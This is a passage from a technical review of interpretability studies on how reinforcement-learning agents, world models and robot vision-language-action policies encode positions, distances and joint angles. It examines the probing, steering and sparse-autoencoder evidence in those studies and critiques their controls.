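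In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a network can represent its future moves in absolute board coordinates. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent with three recurrent convolutional layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board. A linear probe used the 32 numbers at one square to predict whether the agent would step onto that square later and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. A second probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square.

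Both probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares to their input made little difference, so the network stores each square's part of the plan, the agent's next action there, at that square's absolute location.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows this plan in levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a movement direction to the first square of the long route. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

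| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random-direction control shows that simply disturbing those squares often diverts the agent, but the trained directions worked much better. The researchers also used each level in eight rotated and mirrored versions, so the result does not depend on one favoured direction on the board.

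*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineered a recurrent convolutional network that plays Sokoban. It found that the network stores future moves in particular channels, and that the weights between these channels encode a relative quantity, the change in position that each action produces. The network uses these weights to extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, one square at a time.

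A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so a single relative rule such as "one square to the right" works anywhere on an absolute map. Because that rule is in the weights, a researcher who probed only the activations would find only the absolute map.

### Predictions made in advance

Most of these features are useful for the task, so networks might keep only the features their task requires. In 2026, an experimenter tested a strict version of this idea, publishing predictions before training the networks. The hypothesis was that a probe can read a feature from a language model's activations if and only if predicting the next token (a word or symbol) requires that feature.

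The first test used a small transformer trained on 100,000 eight-by-eight mazes. Once a route is under way, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the route began. The experimenter therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, so the prediction failed. The hypothesis also implied that the network would encode distance in the maze, but the probes did not find it.

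The experimenter then proposed a weaker hypothesis, that transformers might carry parts of their input forward whether or not they are useful, but compute new quantities only when the task requires them. A second test used records of website visits. As predicted, a probe could read the size of the first response in a visit from later activations. Under the hypothesis, those activations should not have encoded a running count of large responses, because the network would have to compute it for no apparent purpose. But a probe for the count scored 0.29 higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, and 0.22 higher after correcting for how far along the visit was.

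These failures are a problem for the claim that training removes everything a task does not need, but the maze result has another possible explanation. A route's starting cell is usually near its current cell. A trained network may encode the current cell more clearly than an untrained network does, and a probe could use this to guess the starting cell. A better baseline would be the best guess of the starting cell from the current cell and the goal.

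It is also hard to be sure that a feature is useless. A visitor who has already downloaded several large files may be more likely to download another, so the running count might help predict the next response. Researchers can calculate exactly which variables affect the best action in the Taxi problem, but with real data they usually have to guess.

### Learned simulators of Atari games

Some networks need absolute coordinates because of what they output. In reinforcement learning, a *world model* is a network that learns to simulate an environment so that an agent can train inside it. To predict the next frame of a game, a world model has to put every object in the right place on the screen, whereas the agent might need only the distance from the paddle to the ball.

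In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into a four-by-four grid of tokens, which a transformer uses to predict what comes next. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise from an image. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and the paddle's position almost perfectly from both. In Pong, the R² values for the ball were at least 0.95.

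In IRIS, the part that compresses the image already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The transformer preserved the screen coordinates it received and added almost nothing. Zhang did not probe for relative positions, but decoding them would not show that the models compute them, because a linear probe could obtain the displacement from paddle to ball by subtracting one position from the other.

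The baselines in this study make the probes look better than they should. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, probes scored an R² of −1.21 on an untrained model and −1.31 on the raw pixels. Always guessing the average would score about 0. Scores this far below zero suggest that the baseline probes overfitted their training frames, and stronger regularisation might have improved them a lot.

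Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. But this would be true of almost any direction that influences the output, and Zhang did not compare the probes' directions with random ones. Shifting along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifting along the ball's. This might mean that the model relies more on the paddle, or that the same shift is a bigger disturbance along the paddle's direction.

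In another test, Zhang replaced the tokens of a frame one at a time. In Breakout, replacing the token for the top-left of the screen, which contains the score and some of the bricks, affected the predictions most. Three kinds of replacement gave nearly the same ranking of tokens. The test shows which parts of the screen the predictions depend on, but it can't separate an object's position from its appearance because replacing a token removes both.

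None of these tests measured whether the predicted ball moved. A more direct test would shift the ball's code by the equivalent of ten pixels to the right and check the predicted next frame. If the code is absolute and the model uses it, the ball should appear ten pixels further right and the paddle should stay in place.

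## Positions, distances and joint angles in robot policies

A robot arm's policy usually receives camera images instead of coordinates, so it has to infer an object's position before reaching for it. It may receive other quantities directly, such as the arm's joint angles. In October 2026, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* examined how one such policy, MolmoBot, represents both kinds of quantity. The network contained codes for positions in a fixed frame and for relative quantities.

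### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model has two main parts. The first, a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, processes the camera images and a written instruction, such as "Pick up the mug". The second, the *action expert*, uses the resulting activations to produce motor commands.

Many action experts, including MolmoBot's, use a method called flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe it for two similar models. Training mixes a recorded sequence of actions x₁ with random noise x₀:

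x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

where t lies between 0 and 1. Given this mixture and the activations of the vision-language model, the expert learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change that leads from the noise to the actions. To act, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. MolmoBot takes ten.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) introduced the policy, which was trained entirely on simulated demonstrations. The arm has seven joints and a fixed base. The expert produces actions in sequences of 16, called *chunks*. The robot carries out the first eight actions of each chunk, which takes about half a second, and then the policy runs again.

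MolmoBot consists of a vision-language model and an expert, each with 36 layers. Each layer of the expert takes input from the vision-language model's layer at the same depth, and no information passes the other way. One camera views the scene from outside and another is mounted on the wrist. The vision-language model receives no joint readings, so it has to infer the gripper's position from the images. The expert receives joint readings, but it can get the target's location only from the vision-language model.

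### Gripper and target positions

In each of 945 simulated scenes, the researchers combined ten arm poses with five target placements. They teleported the arm and the target into position and recorded the activations after each move. In an ordinary reach, the gripper moves toward the target, so their positions are correlated. But in this data, the horizontal position of one accounted for at most 2% of the variance in the other's.

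Linear probes recovered the gripper's three coordinates from layer 20 of the vision-language model with an R² of 0.92, and the target's from layer 21 with an R² of 0.75. Both scores come from houses that were not in the probes' training data. Part of the target's score reflects the height of the table, which differs between scenes but not within them. When the researchers subtracted each scene's average position, the target's R² fell to 0.57, while the gripper's stayed at 0.92.

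The study describes each code as a three-dimensional subspace because the scores stopped rising once the probe used three directions. A linear probe with three outputs can use at most three directions, so this is unsurprising. Position may also affect the activations in ways that such a probe does not detect.

Within each subspace, moves of equal length in the room shifted the activations by roughly equal amounts, whatever their direction, and straight paths stayed nearly straight. The layer therefore represents the workspace roughly to scale. The action expert encodes the gripper's position more precisely, with an R² of 0.998, but does not preserve the room's proportions. A map that could only rotate and uniformly rescale the room predicted shifts in the activations with a typical error of 29%, compared with 4% for a map that could also stretch it unevenly.

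The instruction determines which object's position the model encodes this way. A probe for table position trained on all visible objects did not follow the target when it moved, but one trained only on the named target did. The model still encoded other objects, but in the activations for the image regions where they appeared. The target's position became readable from the activations for the instruction's words between layers 12 and 21, whereas the gripper's was readable from the first layer. The model therefore seems to compute the position of the task-relevant object and store it in a form that doesn't depend on where the gripper is.

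### World, base or camera coordinates?

The researchers measured all positions in the frame of the robot's base, but this does not prove that the network uses that frame. It could use another fixed frame, such as that of the house or the exterior camera.

House coordinates are the easiest to rule out because, as with the plume trackers, moving everything together would leave the network's input unchanged. The probes also worked in new houses.

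Base and camera coordinates are harder to separate. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a paper on robot policies that can cope with moving cameras, gives the conversion between them:

p_base = R · p_camera + τ

where R is a rotation and τ a shift. If the camera keeps the same position and angle relative to the base, R and τ are constants, and a linear probe can absorb them. A probe for base coordinates would then work equally well on a layer that used camera coordinates.

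Moving the exterior camera would help show whether the layer encodes the target's position relative to the camera or to the robot's base. If the camera moves 20 centimetres to the left without turning, the target's position relative to the camera shifts 20 centimetres to the right, while its position relative to the base stays the same. A probe trained with the old camera position would be off by 20 centimetres if the layer used camera coordinates. The MolmoBot study reports no such test. There is some reason to expect base coordinates, because MolmoBot's training data varied the positions and optics of the cameras, and the correct joint movements do not depend on where a camera stands.

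A fixed arm's base is part of the robot and also fixed to the world, so a position measured from it is both egocentric and absolute. On a robot that drives around, egocentric and absolute positions would differ. For a fixed arm, it is more useful to compare coordinates measured from the base with coordinates measured from the moving hand.

The position probes cannot settle this either, because a linear probe could compute the target's position by adding the gripper's position and the displacement to the target. The study did not report a probe for the displacement itself, which would have allowed a comparison of precision, but it did probe the displacement's length and direction.

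### Two codes for distance

The distance from gripper to target is a relative quantity that is the same in every coordinate frame. A reaching policy needs a more precise estimate of it near the target, because an error of a few centimetres hardly matters halfway across the table but can ruin a grasp.

For these tests, the researchers moved only the target, to as many as 16 places in each of about 900 scenes. They trained one linear probe on states where the target was less than 15 centimetres from the gripper and another on states where it was 15 to 70 centimetres away. The average errors were about 1.3 and 3.6 centimetres, respectively.

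They then erased one code to see whether the other remained. They removed the far probe's direction from the activations, trained a new far probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this up to 32 times. The R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, but the R² for near distances was still 0.71. Erasing the near directions had the opposite effect.

In a second test, they trained two probes on all the data. For the first probe, they changed every distance below 15 centimetres to 15, and for the second, they changed every distance above 15 to 15. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). To check whether the method created this result, the researchers made synthetic activations that encoded distance along a single direction, with added noise. Two probes trained the same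 way on these activations had a cosine of 0.95.

The synthetic control supports two codes less strongly than it appears to. When the researchers trained the same probe on two halves of the real data, the copies had a cosine of only about 0.23, so even probes for the same quantity pointed in quite different directions. The synthetic data evidently produced much more stable probes. The erasure test is therefore the better evidence for two codes. The two codes could also be parts of one curved path, since the activations trace an L as the target gets closer. The researchers suggest that a single direction may not be precise enough to cover both ranges, but they did not test this.

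Could a probe simply calculate the distance from the two positions? The positions determine it:

distance = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

where the Δ's are the differences between the target's and the gripper's coordinates. A linear probe cannot square them, but the target is usually below the gripper and in front of it, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can be a fair substitute.

The near-distance code is not a linear readout of the position codes. The gripper's position predicted almost none of the variation in near distances, and less than 3% of the near probe's direction lay within the two position subspaces. The study reports no such check for the far code, which is at greater risk of being a readout of position. The arm started from the same pose for each placement of the target, so the target's position alone may largely determine the distance in much of the far data. The researchers could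 check this on the first set of teleports, in which the arm and target moved independently.

One code was enough for the direction from gripper to target. A probe predicted this direction with a median error of 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for always guessing the average direction. After the researchers subtracted everything that a linear model could predict from the two positions and the distance, a probe could still predict the remainder, with an R² of 0.3 to 0.5 for each component. The network has therefore computed directional information that a linear probe could not derive from the positions and distance. The researchers measured direction along the robot base's axes and did not compare these with axes that turn with the hand.

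Similar codes appeared when the researchers ran MolmoBot and two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on recordings from real robots. Linear probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92, and all three policies had separate codes for near and far distances. This evidence about distance is weaker than the evidence from the teleports. The recordings did not include the target's position, so the researchers used the distance to the place where the gripper later closed. That distance shrinks as the grasp approaches, so the apparent distance codes could instead track the time left before the grasp.

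### Turning the wrist code

The researchers read MolmoBot's codes for position, distance and direction but did not edit them, so they did not test whether MolmoBot uses them. They did edit the codes for wrist angle and gripper opening.

In layer 9 of the action expert, the activations for the wrist joint's angle traced an open arc whose ends lay far apart. A circle would be a natural code, because the joint turns from −172.8° to +172.8° and the hand's physical orientations at these limits are only about 14° apart. But the expert receives the angle as a plain number, and the arc preserves the difference between the two limits. In simulation, the researchers also turned the joint through a full circle, past its physical limit. The camera images and the vision-language model's activations were then identical to those at the start, but the expert's activations were not.

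Because the code is curved, adding one fixed vector would not rotate it correctly at every angle. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder to map the activations onto a circle, where a 20° rotation is the same operation from any starting point. For each edit, they rotated the point on the circle, converted it back into an activation and added the resulting difference to the expert's activations.

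The edits turned the arm the wrong way. After a single edit of 20° or 40° in either direction, the next chunk of actions rotated the wrist an average of 0.33° in the opposite direction for each degree of the edit. When the researchers repeated the edit every time the policy ran, for 32 time steps, the wrist rotated 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle, again in the opposite direction.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* explains this as compensation, as in the earlier example of an edited heading code. The policy acts to close the gap between the wrist's encoded angle and the angle it needs. Suppose the wrist is at 0° and should be at 50°. If an edit raises the encoded angle by 30°, the remaining gap appears to be only 20°, so the policy turns the wrist less than it otherwise would. If the wrist were already at 50°, the same edit would make the policy turn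 it backwards.

Compensation is evidence that the network uses the code, because the command depends on the size and sign of the edit. Editing an unused code would have no effect, and the effect of a general disturbance would not reverse when the edit's sign did. The study calls an edit that produces compensation a *belief* edit because it changes the network's estimate of the current state, whereas an *action* edit changes the command itself. A probe cannot distinguish the two kinds of code, since it can decode both equally well.

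The size of the response to repeated edits leaves some doubt, however. Suppose the policy corrects a fixed share k of the remaining gap with each chunk. An edit of e degrees should then have turned the wrist, after n chunks, by

−e · (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

relative to an unedited run. The single edits suggest that k is 0.33, and 32 time steps make four chunks. An alternative is that the edited directions feed into the command with a reversed sign, so that each chunk adds the same turn. For an edit of +30°, the two explanations predict:

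| | After one chunk | After four chunks | After many chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, fixed share of the gap | −10° | −24° | settles at −30° |
| Reversed command | −10° | −40° | keeps turning |
| Observed, scaled to 30° | −10° | −30° to −39° | not reported |

The observed turn lies between the two predictions. The policy may correct more than a fixed share of the gap, or a degree in the autoencoder may correspond to more than a degree for the policy. Compensation remains the more natural explanation because the code closely follows a reading of the current joint angle. However, a longer run would show whether the wrist stops turning.

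A joint angle describes the robot's own posture, not a position in the room or a relation to the target. To decide how far to turn, the policy also needs some representation of the angle the hand should reach. This would be the equivalent of the fly brain's goal-heading signal, and nobody has yet identified it in MolmoBot.

### Editing the gripper command

For the gripper, the researchers used gradients to search for a vector that would reverse the open or close command when added to the activations in layer 32 of the action expert. The search also penalised arm movement, jerky motion and large vectors. They call this method *pullback*.

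The search found vectors that changed the gripper command directly, with no sign of compensation. It was optimised to reverse the command, so its success is less informative than the vectors' resemblance to the network's natural activity. Activations from ordinary runs form two clusters, one for an open gripper and one for a closed gripper, and the vectors pointed from each cluster towards the other. A single direction accounted for about 70% of the vectors' variance. Steering along that direction alone also moved the arm's joints, and the researchers needed more directions to prevent this. They measured these effects in the planned actions and did not have the robot carry them out.

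The same method gave an example of a code that is readable but has little influence. In the vision-language model, a linear probe predicted the gripper command with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20. But by layer 28, editing that code reversed the command no more often than a control edit did.

### Which object and where to reach

To reach for an apple, a policy has to identify the apple and locate it. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, also from October 2026, used interchange interventions to separate these steps in MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. The experiments used 13 pairs of household objects, each photographed in two arrangements with the objects' positions swapped.

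Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers replaced some of the activations in this run with activations from one of three others. What the arm should do depends on what the replaced activations encode:

| Source run | If they encode the layout | If they encode the requested object | If they encode the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
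| A: banana requested, objects exchanged | Reach right | Reach right | Reach left |
| B: banana requested, same layout | Reach left | Reach right | Reach right |
| C: apple requested, objects exchanged | Reach right | Reach left | Reach right |

No two columns are the same, so the three swaps together can identify the code. The researchers measured how far each swap moved the planned path towards the other object. A score of 0 means the path did not move towards it, and 1 means it moved as far as it would if the robot were asked for that object.

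The first experiment replaced what the action expert reads from the vision-language model. In MolmoBot, most of the effect came from a narrow band of layers. Replacing the connection at layer 24 alone gave a score above 0.5, averaged over swaps B and C, and replacing three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. Swap A, which changes the object and the layout but leaves the target in the same place, moved the path by at most 0.022 in any of the three policies. This matches the last column of the table, so the expert appears to receive the target's location rather than a description of the scene in which it must find the target itself.

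Swap A could also have had no effect because the expert received both the layout and the name of the object and combined them. To test this, the researchers separately replaced the activations for the image, the noun and all the text in the same layers. Swap A still had almost no effect, while the other two swaps had large effects.

Swaps in earlier layers showed that activations for the image carried the layout and those for the noun carried the object's identity. In later layers, activations for the text carried the target's location, even when the text was the same in both runs. In MolmoAct2, swapping the activations for just four words and punctuation marks in the prompt reproduced 89% of the effect of swapping those for all the text at layer 18. This agrees with the probes of MolmoBot, which read the target's position best from the instruction at layer 21, just before the band of layers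 that affects the expert most.

Each swap replaced whole activations, so the two results do not show that the expert uses the three directions found by the position probe. A stricter test would replace only those three directions. The swaps also do not show which frame of reference the expert uses. The arm was in the same pose in both runs, so the target's position relative to the base, its displacement from the gripper and a plan for the movement all carried the same information. The study notes that "location" could mean a coordinate or a motor plan.

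Starting the arm in different places in the source and edited runs would help distinguish a position relative to the base from a displacement from the gripper. Suppose that in the source run the target is 20 cm left of the base and the gripper starts 10 cm right of it, while in the edited run the gripper starts in line with the base. If the swap transfers the target's position relative to the base, the arm should reach for a point 20 cm left of the base. If it transfers the displacement from the gripper, which is 30 cm to the left, the arm should reach for a point 30 cm left of the base. If it transfers a plan for the joints, the arm might not reach exactly for either point.

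The swaps cover only the first moment of each attempt, but a retraining experiment suggests that the same layers matter later too. A version of MolmoBot whose expert could read only layers 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the original. After equal amounts of further training, a version that read only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of attempts, compared with 17.8% for one that read only layer 12.

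Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions given to π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7. In both, gradient-based estimates suggested that reversing a direction word such as "left" had a larger effect on the action expert than naming an object that was not in the scene. The estimates closely matched the results of real swaps in GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09). The comparison measures error relative to the original demonstration, so it shows that direction words influence the actions but not that the policy interprets them correctly. It is compatible with the banana swaps, because the policy has nowhere else to reach when the named object is absent.

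### Predicting and steering where objects go

The probes described so far ask where an object is now. In September 2026, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether a policy's activations also determine where it will be after a given sequence of actions. They define linear probing of a future quantity by

ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

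Here x is the physical state, u is the sequence of actions and F_u(x) is the resulting state. ψ is a quantity such as the height of a mug, λ(x) is the activation and γ(u) is a probe direction that depends on the actions. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Their worked example is a vehicle with sideways position p_y and a small heading angle θ. After it drives for a fixed time, its sideways position is

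p_y + θ · S₁ + S₂₁

where S₁ is the distance driven and S₂₁ is the extra sideways movement caused by turning on the way. A vehicle that starts at p_y = 0 with a heading of 0.1 radians and drives 2 metres without turning ends up 0.2 metres to the side. If an activation contains (p_y, θ, 1), a probe with the weights (1, S₁, S₂₁) predicts the result exactly. The state supplies the first list and the actions supply the second.

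S₁ and S₂₁ belong to the *signature* of the actions, a list of integrals that summarises a path. Jeong and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth systems and short time spans, some finite representation supports such predictions to any desired accuracy. They construct this representation from the equations of motion, so they do not show that training produces it.

A second theorem concerns steering. It assumes that the linear probe is exact and that the policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend exponentially on ⟨λ, S(u)⟩, where S(u) is the signature. If α is the amount of steering along the direction that the probe supplies, then

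rate of change of the average ψ with α = variance of ψ

A variance is never negative, so more steering can never lower the average.

Jeong and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenVLA-OFT, which had to put two mugs on two plates. At 404 moments, they tried 32 short action sequences in a simulator. Linear probes of the current state read the mugs' coordinates with an R² of 0.58 to 0.97, but these readings poorly predicted the mugs' heights after the actions (R² of 0.64 and 0.62). Adding a term that combined the activations with the signature raised these scores to 0.95 and 0.96. The activations therefore contain information about how an action's effect depends on the situation, such as whether the gripper is holding the mug.

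The steering theorem does not apply directly, because OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same actions from the same activations. Jeong and colleagues therefore calculated how a change in the last layer would alter the actions, and used the probe to choose the change with the best predicted outcome. For comparison, they steered along the direction of the probe for the current value. The table gives the median effect, in millimetres, of moving from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one:

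| Quantity to increase | Direction chosen through the actions | Probe for the current value | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of the second mug | +11.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the second mug to its plate | +12.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the white mug | +8.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
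| Closeness of the gripper to the second mug | +9.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The first method worked almost as well as a direction calculated with the simulator. Its effect also lasted when the researchers steered the policy for 2.4 seconds. The gripper ended 9 centimetres from the white mug with positive steering, 11.8 without steering and 20 with negative steering. Steering towards the second mug brought the gripper about 3 centimetres closer to it, but the robot still went for the white mug first.

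In the MolmoBot study's terms, these are action edits. Jeong and colleagues chose each direction for its effect on the commands, so the edits' success shows that the probe correctly predicts how the commands will affect the mugs, but not that the policy uses an encoding of the mugs' positions.

Steering with the probe for the current value comes closer to testing such a code, and the results are mixed. Jeong and colleagues suggest compensation as a possible explanation for the reversed effects but did not test it. Compensation would explain why the white mug moved away from its plate when the edit made it appear closer, but not why the second mug moved slightly towards its plate. Ordinary correlation could also produce reversed effects. A mug that is high above the table is often about to come down, so a probe for height may partly pick up the command to lower it. Strengthening the probe's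 direction would then lower the mug even if the policy never used its height.

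## Sparse autoencoder features in robot policies

A probe can only find a quantity that a researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it could in principle reveal a reference frame that nobody thought to probe for. But in robot policies, the results have depended heavily on how researchers name and sort the features.

### Learning features without labels

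Ahmed and colleagues built a system called MIND, which uses sparse autoencoder features to detect and explain a robot policy's failures. Given an activation x, their autoencoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

α_i = γ_i · f_i(x)

x̂ = b_dec + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has a direction u_i of length one, a scale γ_i and an activity α_i, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

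‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. If x has a component of strength c along one feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with that direction, the loss is lowest when the feature's activity is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a component of strength 5 is reconstructed as 4, while one of strength 0.8 is left out and becomes part of the reconstruction error.

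This objective suits things that are usually absent, such as the gripper closing. But the hand's x coordinate always has some value, so the autoencoder might represent it with many features, each active in one part of the workspace, like place cells. Someone inspecting features one at a time could miss such a code, as they could miss MolmoBot's three-dimensional position codes.

The autoencoder for layer 20 of the OpenVLA policy had 16,384 features for 4,096-dimensional activations, with about 50 features active at a time. On one group of tasks, its reconstruction missed 19.5% of the variance. The later steps cannot detect any position code that might be in that missing variance.

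### Names that hold in new episodes

Researchers often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed a list of concepts in advance and had a program match features to them. A feature "fires" when its activity exceeds a threshold, and the program tries four thresholds between 0% and 30% of the feature's maximum. For each concept it computes

precision = firings where the concept is true / all firings

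recall = firings where the concept is true / all cases where the concept is true

A feature can be named after a concept if it has fired at least 50 times, with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the name of the one with the highest recall. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, the gripper is about to close in 190 of them, and the gripper is about to close 2,000 times in all. Precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and recall is 190/2,000 = 0.095, so the feature can be named after this concept.

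The name must then meet the same minimum thresholds on episodes that were not used to choose it. The firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one. For OpenVLA, these episodes included unseen starting layouts and an unseen task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks.

Raw activation coordinates, random directions and an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no feature names that held up. In π0.5, the sparse autoencoders found features for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions.

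### Relations, coming actions and places

The concepts fall into a few groups:

| Kind of concept | Examples | Does it depend on where the scene is? | Clamped to test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation or state | Gripper near bowl, bowl grasped | No | No |
| Coming action | Arm down next, gripper closing next | No, though "down" is a fixed direction | Yes |
| Object in an image patch | Basket, robot arm | The name does not, but the patch has a fixed place in the image | No |
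| Absolute place | None | – | – |

The list contains no regions of the workspace, so the naming rule could not have identified a feature that encodes absolute position. A feature that fired whenever the hand was over the left side of the table would have been left unnamed or named after something that usually happens there.

The low recall floor makes this more likely. Suppose the gripper is near the bowl in 1,000 frames, and the bowl is on the left in 300 of them. A feature that fires in exactly those 300 frames has perfect precision and a recall of 0.30 for "gripper near bowl". It would get that name even though it also depends on absolute position.

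New layouts help show whether a feature tracks an object or a fixed location only if the objects move far enough. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues shifted objects by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and turned them by up to 45°. After such a shift, a feature tied to one small area would often fire in the wrong place and lose precision. It could still pass the test if it fired only when the bowl was in that area.

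One comparison used a fixed position, in the image rather than the room. A feature named for the basket had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 when predicting the basket from the position of the image patch alone. The feature therefore responds to the object and not just to a part of the image.

To look for features that encode absolute position, researchers could divide the workspace into cells and add "hand in this cell" to the list. They would then have to vary the positions of the objects and the arm's starting pose independently, so that the hand's cell no longer predicted whether it was near the bowl.

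### Clamping a motion feature

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA acts on its features for coming movements. They clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity while the policy controlled the arm, then measured the share of steps in which the arm's command pointed the named way. For comparison, they clamped other features to the same multiple of their own maximum and added random directions of equal size. Some of the results, by group of LIBERO tasks, were:

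| Task group and motion | No clamp | Feature for the motion | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, while the controls raised it by at most 0.08. Both exceptions were downward movements, and clamping all the features named for "down" at once raised their shares to 1.00. The 14 concepts cover only seven different motions, because the count treats each task group separately.

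Ahmed and colleagues provide strong evidence that single features can drive OpenVLA's movements. They clamped only features for upcoming actions, so their results provide little evidence about relations such as "gripper near bowl".

Shares close to 1.00 suggest that the arm kept going. If a "+x" feature encoded a target place far along the x axis, the arm would stop or turn back once it reached the target. A more direct test would start the arm on the far side of the supposed target, where a place feature would bring it back and a direction feature would push it further away.

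Clamping the "+x" feature in π0.5 had the reversed effect described earlier, reducing the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features raised it to 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues then looked for features aligned with the gradient, the direction that does increase movement along +x. Most of the closest matches were labeled "−x", with a precision of at most 0.37. Clamping one of them raised the share to 1.00, but the robot no longer completed any of its tasks. None of these features was precise enough to qualify under the naming rule.

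Compensation could explain the reversal. The flow-matching formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − x_t) / (1 − t)

The left side is the change that the action expert predicts. On the right, x₁ is the finished action and x_t is the partly finished one. If a feature encodes how far the partly finished action already points along +x, then raising it makes the expert predict a smaller remaining change and add less movement along +x. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this, but they found on a physical robot that more than half of the variance at the expert's last step copied the action it was producing.

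### General or memorised?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features belong to particular episodes or scenes, and they call these features *memorised*. A *general* feature responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping, across many episodes.

For every feature, they computed the share of episodes in which it ever comes on (its coverage), how many times it comes on in those episodes, its average peak activity, and how long it stays on as a fraction of the episode. They labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general, and fitted a classifier to those labels. For policies trained on LIBERO it computes

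s = −4.20 + 1.89 · onsets + 1.80 · coverage + 0.52 · peak − 0.36 · run length

and calls a feature general if 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) is above one half. The classifier sorted the features in the language-model layers as follows:

| Policy | Training data | General features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 188 of 7,175 (2.6%) |
| π0.5 | DROID, varied real-world demonstrations | 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) |

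One feature that the classifier mislabeled may be an absolute code. Feature 1939 in π0.5 activated during the first 20 time steps of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task. Swann and colleagues think it encodes the arm's "home" position, where every episode starts. It had one onset per episode, a peak activity of 0.037 and a run length of 0.127, so s is −1.02 and its probability of being general is 0.27. Even with 100% coverage, a feature with one onset per episode needs a peak activity of about 1 to count as general. The classifier is therefore biased against features that encode a place the arm visits once per episode.

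For an arm with a fixed base, the home position is both egocentric and absolute. The feature could also encode joint angles or the untouched scene at the start of an episode. Returning the arm to its home position halfway through an episode would show whether the pose alone activates the feature.

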